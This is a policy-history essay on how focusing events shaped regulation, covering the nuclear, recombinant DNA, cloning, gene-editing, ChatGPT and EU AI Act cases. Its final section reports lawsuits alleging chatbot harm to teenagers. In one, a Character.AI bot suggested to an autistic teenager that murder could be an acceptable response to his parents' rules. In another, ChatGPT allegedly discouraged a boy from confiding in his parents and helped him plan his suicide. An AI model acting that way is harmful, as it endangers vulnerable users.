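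After Fukushima, the IAEA was as capable as it had been in 1986 and again acted within about six months, but its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the fallout had blown out over the Pacific, so other governments had less reason to complain, and rules on warning neighbouring countries already existed. The remaining issue was reactor safety, which was harder. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have pushed countries to upgrade old plants. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration with no legal force. Only the European Union responded with binding international law, by tightening its nuclear safety directive in 2014.

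Germany's response was far more drastic than anything the IAEA discussed, even though the accident happened some 9,000 kilometres away and harmed nobody in Germany. In October 2010 the German parliament had voted to let the country's reactors run for an average of twelve more years. Three days after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended that decision, and soon had the oldest reactors shut down. On 30 June 2011, 111 days after the accident, the same parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

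The German parliament reversed itself within nine months, with no national election in between, which is very strong evidence that the Fukushima accident mattered. Parliament had a proposal ready, because Merkel was largely restoring a phase-out law that an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed in 2002. Germans had also distrusted nuclear power since Chernobyl, when fallout reached their fields. Merkel's party feared losing votes, too. In late March 2011 it lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. The phase-out law survived a challenge in the constitutional court, though the power companies won some compensation. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

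More than 150,000 people in Japan had to leave their homes. The country set up a new, more independent regulator in 2012 and began restarting reactors in 2015.

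## Recombinant DNA, Dolly the sheep and gene-edited babies: demonstrations that led to restrictions

People who want a technology restricted do not always have to wait for an accident. Sputnik mostly led governments to promote technology, but several demonstrations in biology led to restrictions. Scientists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s, announced a cloned sheep in 1997, and announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. None of these events caused visible injuries, though the last exposed children to risks that nobody could measure.

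### The moratorium and the guidelines of 1976

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his student Janet Mertz were preparing to do this with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her alarmed instructor telephoned Berg to warn that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger but could not rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

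Others soon did similar work with different genes. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined bacterial genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee publicly asked scientists around the world to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

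About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three days of technical argument in which each group of specialists suspected the others of wanting to restrict its work. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they agreed, with four or five votes against, to restart most experiments under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. A day later, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, adopted the agreement as interim rules.

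The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the call for a moratorium. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest into levels of containment. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The guidelines also required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

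The guidelines bound scientists who took federal money, because the NIH and other agencies could withdraw it. Companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines therefore fall between a voluntary measure and a binding rule on the five-step scale.

The experiments attracted little public attention until the scientists themselves warned about them. Time's *Doomsday* describes how newspapers largely ignored the subject until Asilomar and then printed scare headlines. The scientists proposed restrictions even though they stood to lose the most from them, which is unusual and probably explains why the rules came so easily.

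Some of the public wanted stricter limits than the NIH's. On the day the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at the city's universities, and in July it imposed a moratorium. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". A panel of residents questioned experts for five months, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, and in February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Maryland, New York and several towns besides Cambridge also passed laws. In 1982 the biotechnology company Biogen was still negotiating with Cambridge over limits on the volume of bacteria it could grow, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*.

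### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. Scientists who broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A milder House bill would have applied the NIH's safety requirements to all laboratories, public and private, for two years. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for Congress, reports that both bills got through committee but neither reached a floor vote.

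New evidence about safety was a major reason the bills lost support. In June 1977, experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and judged it very unlikely that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a germ that causes epidemics. By about the end of that year, scientists had completed more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. Several of those who had first raised the alarm changed their minds, and Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported at the time that they worked hard to block the toughest provisions.

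Supporters of legislation also disagreed about preemption, or whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Universities wanted an override because they feared more councils like Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard backed a House bill with strong federal standards and withdrew its support after an amendment weakened them. Environmentalists and some local politicians wanted stricter local laws to stand.

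Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, suggest that the technology's promise may have outweighed the ethical concerns, and point out that scientists had used it to make human insulin by 1978. This is only a partial explanation, because Kennedy's bill had stalled in October 1977, eleven months before Genentech announced the insulin.

The guidelines probably weakened the case for a statute, since Congress could see that somebody was already dealing with the problem. But they relied on trust, and in 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and started again. A Senate subcommittee questioned them sharply that November, but nobody had been hurt, and the breach did not revive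 the bills. The result might well have been different if a laboratory worker had fallen ill.

The NIH then relaxed its guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, its director, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they had needed revision within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. But the rules included no procedure for changing them, so the revision took until January 1979. Fredrickson disliked the idea of a statute, which may have biased his account, but others also describe the first version as too strict. In 1981 the NIH exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain. Two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

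Similarly, West Germany adopted guidelines by 1978, and a proposed law on genetic engineering failed in 1980 because research organisations resisted it, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

### Dolly and the bans on cloning people

Dolly was born in Scotland in July 1996, and newspapers reported the birth on 23 February 1997. Researchers had taken the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Dolly was a genetic copy of the adult, and people immediately asked whether humans could be cloned the same way.

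The next day, President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission to report within 90 days. On 4 March, nine days after the news broke, he barred federal agencies from funding the cloning of human beings and asked private laboratories to observe a voluntary ban. The White House transcript (1997) records his appeal to "resist the temptation to replicate ourselves".

Clinton issued the order quickly because it changed little. *Clinton And Cloning* (Palca, 1997) reported that day that no federal project was trying to clone anyone. The government had refused since 1994 to pay for creating human embryos for research, and Congress had included a similar ban in its spending bills since 1996. Lisa Seachrist, a journalist covering biotechnology, explained that these restrictions did not clearly apply to embryos meant for implantation or to every agency. Dolly led Clinton to close these gaps.

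States went further, beginning with California, which passed the first state ban later in 1997 as a five-year moratorium. Michigan and Rhode Island followed in 1998. By 2017, Spivak and colleagues counted as many as 17 states with bans on the practice and two more that withheld state money.

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened a protocol for signature on 12 January 1998, 323 days after the news about Dolly. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The Council had finished a general convention on human rights and biomedicine shortly before that news, so diplomats could attach the ban to it. The protocol came into force in March 2001 and binds only the countries that ratify it. Britain and Germany did not sign it.

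Britain's own ban followed a court case. Ministers had assumed that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, under which a public authority licenses work with embryos, already covered cloning. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not, because the Act defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation and cloning involves none. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. British politicians cared about cloning because of Dolly, but it was the ruling that prompted them to act, nearly five years later.

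The United States still has no federal ban on cloning a baby, although hardly anyone in Congress defended the idea. Legislators disagreed over cloned embryos that nobody intended to implant. Researchers hoped to treat disease with stem cells from these embryos, but extracting the cells would destroy the embryos. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban the creation of any cloned embryo. They rejected a ban on implantation alone because they believed it would allow scientists to create human lives on condition that they ended them. Scientists and patients' groups would accept only a ban on implantation.

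Each side could block the other. In February 1998 a broad ban failed in the Senate when only 42 senators voted to take it up. The House passed broad bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate acted on neither. Spivak and colleagues caution that nobody can be sure why the bills failed. They also mention low demand for cloning and a general dislike of regulation as possible reasons, but neither explains why the House voted for a ban twice. Britain avoided the deadlock because its Parliament had settled in 1990 that some embryo research was legal, and had voted in early 2001 to allow it for more purposes. Parliament could then ban reproductive cloning without reopening the argument over embryo research.

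### He Jiankui and China's new laws

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to alter the CCR5 gene in embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the alteration on to their own children. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost at once. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent him from infecting his children, so the experiment exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit.

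The announcement was a mixed event, like Hiroshima, because people objected both to the danger to the twins and to the idea of editing human heredity.

Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no serious penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues and found that all three had forged ethics documents. A third gene-edited child had been born by then.

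China's Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and not to endanger health or violate ethics. Officials had been preparing the code for years and added this clause after the scandal. In December 2020, 25 months after the announcement, the legislature amended the criminal law to make implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

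China's legislature faces no organised opposition, so the case is a poor guide to how long a democracy would take to pass a similar law. But the new offence matches what He Jiankui did so closely that his announcement almost certainly caused it.

The United States had acted three years before He's announcement, in response to earlier experiments on embryos. In December 2015 President Barack Obama signed a spending bill with a clause that stopped the FDA from considering applications to make heritable changes to human embryos. No clinical trial can begin without FDA permission, so the restriction was simple to impose, as with drug approval. Spivak and colleagues complain that Congress cut off a national debate that had barely started and obstructed a technique for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease.

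### What these cases had that Sputnik lacked

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a useful comparison. Prominent ethicists had been calling for restrictions for years when the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978.

| Demonstration | Main objection | Rival to catch up with | Who wanted the technology | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Military danger | Yes | Armed forces, scientists | None for years |
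| Recombinant DNA | Accidents | No | Scientists, then companies | Funding rules, later relaxed |
| IVF | Moral | No | Infertile couples, doctors | In the US, on federal research money only |
| Dolly | Moral | No | Very few people, for making babies | Bans in many countries |
| Gene-edited babies | Moral, and danger to the children | No | Few people so far | Criminal offence in China |

Moral objection helped bring about restrictions, but it was not enough in the case of IVF. Spivak and colleagues found 32 bills from 1977 to 1982 that mentioned IVF, but 30 were really about abortion and none of the 32 became law. Government-funded IVF research needed approval from a federal board that ceased to exist, which blocked the funding for more than a decade, but private clinics were free to treat patients. Restrictions did not always require moral objection either, since most of the scientists at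 Asilomar were worried about infections.

The absence of a rival probably mattered more. Americans who feared Sputnik wanted a satellite of their own, but nobody saw human cloning as a race between the United States and Scotland. China competes hard with other countries in biotechnology, but it could still outlaw gene-edited babies because the ban did not put it at a disadvantage. It kept funding other gene-editing research.

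Banning cloned or gene-edited babies was also easier because legislators could define one act, putting the embryo in a womb, and leave the rest of the field alone. The American cloning bills failed where they went further. With recombinant DNA, the same technique could make a dangerous bacterium or a valuable medicine, so regulators had no single act to ban. They had to grade hundreds of experiments by guesswork and then revise the grades.

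The influence of commercial interest is harder to judge. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and Boyer helped to found Genentech in 1976. The rules loosened as the industry grew and as evidence accumulated that the work was safe. Commercial pressure may have contributed, but the safety evidence would have been a good reason to loosen the rules anyway.

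### Whether such bans are easy

A sceptic can reply that governments find it easy to ban something hardly anyone wants to do. The history of cloning supports this. Clinton's order stopped no existing project, and politicians could oppose cloned babies without angering an industry or many voters. IVF, by contrast, had thousands of potential patients, and Congress never came close to banning it.

The 1974 moratorium is the best counterexample. Berg, Cohen and their colleagues were competing to make discoveries, yet they gave up experiments they very much wanted to do. However, they had agreed only to a pause, and within three years many of them were lobbying against a law. The case shows that a demonstration can lead researchers to give up work they value, voluntarily and for a while. It is weak evidence that a legislature could have imposed the same restraint on people who objected.

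A ban can be useful even when demand is low, because a single willing scientist may be enough to cause the feared abuse. Spivak and colleagues argued in 2017 that market forces and professional regulation seemed to have prevented the abuses people feared from cloning, and that the same might happen with gene editing without a federal ban. The following year, He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, announced the birth of gene-edited twins. China had professional rules against what he did, but no criminal law that specifically named it.

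## The release of ChatGPT and the AI rules that followed

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT as a free online chatbot on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, 100 million people were using it two months later. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write more of it. The release was a capability demonstration, and at first there was no known harm to anyone. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the release as a focusing event and attributes part of its reach to Microsoft, which built the technology into products people already used.

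### AI policy before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, American officials mostly thought of AI as a matter of economic growth and competition. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Forty mentioned at least one event such as a technical advance, a program's victory at a game or a move by a rival country. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Newspapers had by then reported wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars, but these incidents rarely appeared in the strategy documents. Schiff studied mainly the executive branch, so members of Congress may have paid more attention to such incidents.

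The European Union was already writing an AI law when ChatGPT was released. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with a system of checks that *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces to EU product safety law. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and imposed almost none on others such as spam filtering. A model that could write poems, computer code and letters rejecting job applicants did not fit this scheme because it had no single use.

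### The first year

Americans grew more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release, though not immediately. The Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021, and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the release. The figure rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. This pattern does not fit well with Anthony Downs's cycle, in which public alarm gives way to boredom.

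Experts added to the alarm. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading AI companies carried on, although the biologists of 1974 had complied with a similar request. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

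Italy imposed the first binding restriction on 30 March 2023, 120 days after the release. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The service returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to their data being used for training. The authority could act quickly because it was enforcing the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. It could also cite a small harm incident, a fault that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days earlier.

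OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May that regulation was "essential" and suggested that the government license powerful models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a state safety bill.

China was the first large country to write binding rules specifically for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Its internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. Companies offering these services to the public had to use lawfully obtained data, label some of their output and keep out content the government forbids. Services that could sway public opinion needed a security assessment. The regulator had softened the draft, which would have made companies guarantee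 that their training data was accurate, and it exempted systems that were not open to the public.

ChatGPT was not officially available in China, but Chinese companies were hurrying to build equivalents. China's regulator had already regulated recommendation algorithms earlier in 2022, and had issued rules on AI-made images, voices and text on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release probably determined the timing of the 2023 measures, but much of their content came from this existing programme of regulation.

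The American government relied on voluntary and executive measures. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and develop ways to mark AI-made content. On 30 October, 334 days after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to report on the training and safety testing of models above a certain size. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

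### How the EU rewrote its bill

The AI Act is the best case for studying ChatGPT's influence because its drafts show what legislators wanted before and after the release. The Commission had proposed the text, but the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both had to agree on it.

| Text | Date | Duties for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | None specifically |
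| Slovenian draft in the Council | November 2021 | None, unless somebody sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered |
| Council's position | 6 December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements where it could serve a high-risk purpose, with details to come later |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | Duties for all foundation models, whatever their use |
| Provisional agreement | December 2023 | Basic duties for most models, stricter ones for the most powerful |

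The Council of the EU adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, and the text already contained new provisions on general-purpose AI (*General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). Governments had negotiated these provisions for about a year, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) says that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others had warned in August 2021 about the gap in the Act. ChatGPT, he writes, "made it politically impossible to ignore". Uuk helped to shape the resulting rules and so has an interest in defending them, but the dates support his account.

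Parliament's text was a larger change. The Council would have applied requirements to a general-purpose system only if it might serve a high-risk purpose. Parliament put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. These developers would have had to assess and reduce risks and register their models in an EU database. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the May 2023 committee vote, developers of models that generate content would also have had to disclose that the content was machine-made and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. The full Parliament approved its position by 499 votes to 28.

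*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes European policymakers as caught off guard by ChatGPT. But CAIS's *How the European Parliament Discussed AI* (2026) reports that Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who studied parliamentary debates, found that the stories members told about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. Both accounts can be true, because members already believed that Europe could and should govern AI, so they could add another kind of system to the bill without changing that basic view.

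### The revolt of November 2023

By late October 2023, negotiators seemed close to agreeing that the stricter duties should apply only to the most powerful models. Then, at a technical meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

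In a joint paper, Germany, France and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that their plan would impose no penalties at first. Two young companies, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, had argued that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American and Chinese competitors.

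Europe's governments did not want to restrain their own developers in a race they were losing, and their argument resembles the one that led Americans to spend money after Sputnik. The release of ChatGPT had also strengthened the opposition to regulation. Mistral was founded after the release, and Aleph Alpha had just obtained funding commitments of $500 million. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, similarly treat generative AI as a focusing event that helped to concentrate power in large technology companies.

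On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept two levels of duties but weakened them. Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks, a marathon that Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call unprecedented in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. ChatGPT had therefore led to a new chapter in the Act and also nearly caused it to fail. If the talks had failed, the European elections of June 2024 would have delayed the whole law considerably. Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August, 610 days after ChatGPT's release.

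### The duties and the compute threshold

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", meaning society-wide risk, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

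The legislators chose to identify models with systemic risk by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 of these operations (ten trillion trillion) is presumed to have the capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The Commission has estimated that this much training costs tens of millions of euros.

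Training computation is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is only a rough guide to danger because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and add models below it to the list. Biden's order had set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the Act's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that thisaurally became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. CSIS adds that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Companies often keep their computation figures secret, so the true number of models in each group is probably higher.

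The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Act left the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, take them off the European market, and impose fines. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Models released before August 2025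 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Congress and the revoked order

Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced more than 150 bills about AI. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 of them. None became law. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024, he and three colleagues published a plan in which their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in research spending.

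Congress paid plenty of attention to AI in 2023 but had no bill that most members had already debated. The education law of 1958 and the drug law of 1962 had both followed years of debate, whereas legislators in 2023 were still asking whether the problem was extinction, discrimination, copyright or jobs. The lack of a ready-made proposal was only part of the explanation. Each party controlled one chamber, and this Congress passed unusually few laws on any subject, so it was a poor test of whether a demonstration can open a decision window.

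President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he told agencies to remove policies that held back American AI. The order's computation threshold survived because state legislators had copied it into their bills. The American testing institute also survived, but its new name dropped the word "safety". Later summits dropped the word too. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026.

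### California's veto and the lighter state laws

California came close to enacting a strict AI law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. Owners of large computing centres would have had to check who their customers were.

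The AI Now Institute calls the bill a "narrow regulatory intervention", while experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. These assessments differ because the bill would have covered few companies but placed heavier duties on them than the AI Act does. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic first objected, then wrote after amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that it would harm California's economy.

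Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence about smaller ones. This can hardly have been his main reason, because a year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also covers only very large models and places its main duties on companies with revenues of at least $500 million. The biggest difference was that SB 53 demanded less of developers.

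SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who warn the authorities. The bill drops the shutdown requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

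New York's RAISE Act became weaker in the same way. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An early version required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the final text omits both provisions. It also omits an earlier provision covering cheaper models made by "distillation", in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. CSIS thinks the sponsors were probably reacting to DeepSeek's R1 when they added that provision. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 and approved a bill, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

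CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those close to companies' existing practice became law. Even if this shows that the industry wrote its own rules, the laws add a penalty for breaking a required safety plan, whereas a company can quietly abandon a voluntary one. Much of the material for the 2025 bill came out of Wiener's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed it, he commissioned an expert report whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers shaped the next bill. This was the slow work that Kingdon describes in the policy stream, and it happened without a new shock comparable to ChatGPT's release.

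The federal government could still preempt the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Congress had still not overridden the state laws by late 2026. The paper also reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. That number was growing well before ChatGPT, and it includes laws on many subjects besides powerful models.

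### What ChatGPT changed and what lasted

The release drew attention to AI and best explains the timing of China's measures, Biden's order and Parliament's rewriting of the AI Act. It had less effect on the content of binding rules. Italy used an existing law, China extended a series of regulations, and Europe had a bill to which legislators could add a chapter. The main European innovations after November 2022 were the computation threshold and the duties that apply to a model regardless of its use. Without ChatGPT, the EU would very probably still have passed an AI Act, with something like the Council's weaker clause on general-purpose systems.

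The newer part of the Act has kept to its schedule better than the original core. The duties for high-risk uses, which the Commission proposed in 2021, were due to apply in August 2026. In June 2026 governments gave final approval to a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause. Colorado passed its own law on high-risk uses in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

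One reason for the difference may be the number of companies affected. Rules on hiring, lending and medical devices apply to thousands of firms, many of them small, whereas the strictest duties for models apply to a handful of rich companies that already do much of what the law requires.

Some supporters of regulation think that advocates tried to use the window too early. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that it had been too small for their ambitions. He wrote that laws against dangers that do not yet exist impose costs immediately but bring benefits later, and that warnings that seem not to come true make the next warning less credible. Opponents, in his view, had also learned to work together in fights such as the one over SB 1047. He favored concentrating on building expert institutions and waiting for more tangible risks before pressing for binding rules,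 although he accepted that this advice is worse if AI becomes dangerous suddenly.

Leicht was right that Biden's order was fragile, but later events have given less support to his view of binding rules. California and New York both passed laws within thirteen months of his article, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models came into force on time. The testing institutes he preferred survived the change of government in Washington, but officials can rename and redirect an institute far more easily than they can repeal a statute.

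## Deaths linked to chatbots and AI-made sexual images: harm that led to narrow laws

While legislators argued over what powerful models might do one day, people were complaining about AI products already on sale. Parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths, and schoolgirls found AI-made nude pictures of themselves online. Each incident harmed far fewer people than thalidomide did, but the victims were identifiable and their parents were willing to testify. By the end of 2026, their cases had led to binding rules in the United States and Europe.

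### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself on 28 February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. Hardly anyone outside his family knew of the connection until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The *New York Times* published the story on 23 October. Two Texas families sued in December. In one of those cases, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a chatbot suggested to a 17-year-old with autism that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules.

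In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Many more families and users have sued since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count sixteen complaints from the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners alone.

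The companies have mostly disputed what the conversations prove rather than whether they took place. Proving that a chatbot caused a death is much harder than proving that a conversation happened. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people would have died whatever the chatbot did, and some may be alive because of it. A lawsuit can show that a chatbot gave one child terrible responses, but it can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

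The courts have not settled the question of blame either. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead in May 2025, but Character.AI and Google settled with her and several other families in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. The cases against OpenAI were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described relatives waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

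As with thalidomide, the harm had little political effect until somebody publicised it, in this case through lawsuits. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had also used Character.AI, died three months before Setzer, but her family did not sue until September 2025, too late to influence the first laws.

### New York's and California's rules for companions

New York acted first. Governor Hochul included rules for "AI companions" in the state budget, which she signed on 9 May 2025, 198 days after the Setzer story appeared. Putting a new rule in the budget is convenient because legislators have to pass a budget every year.

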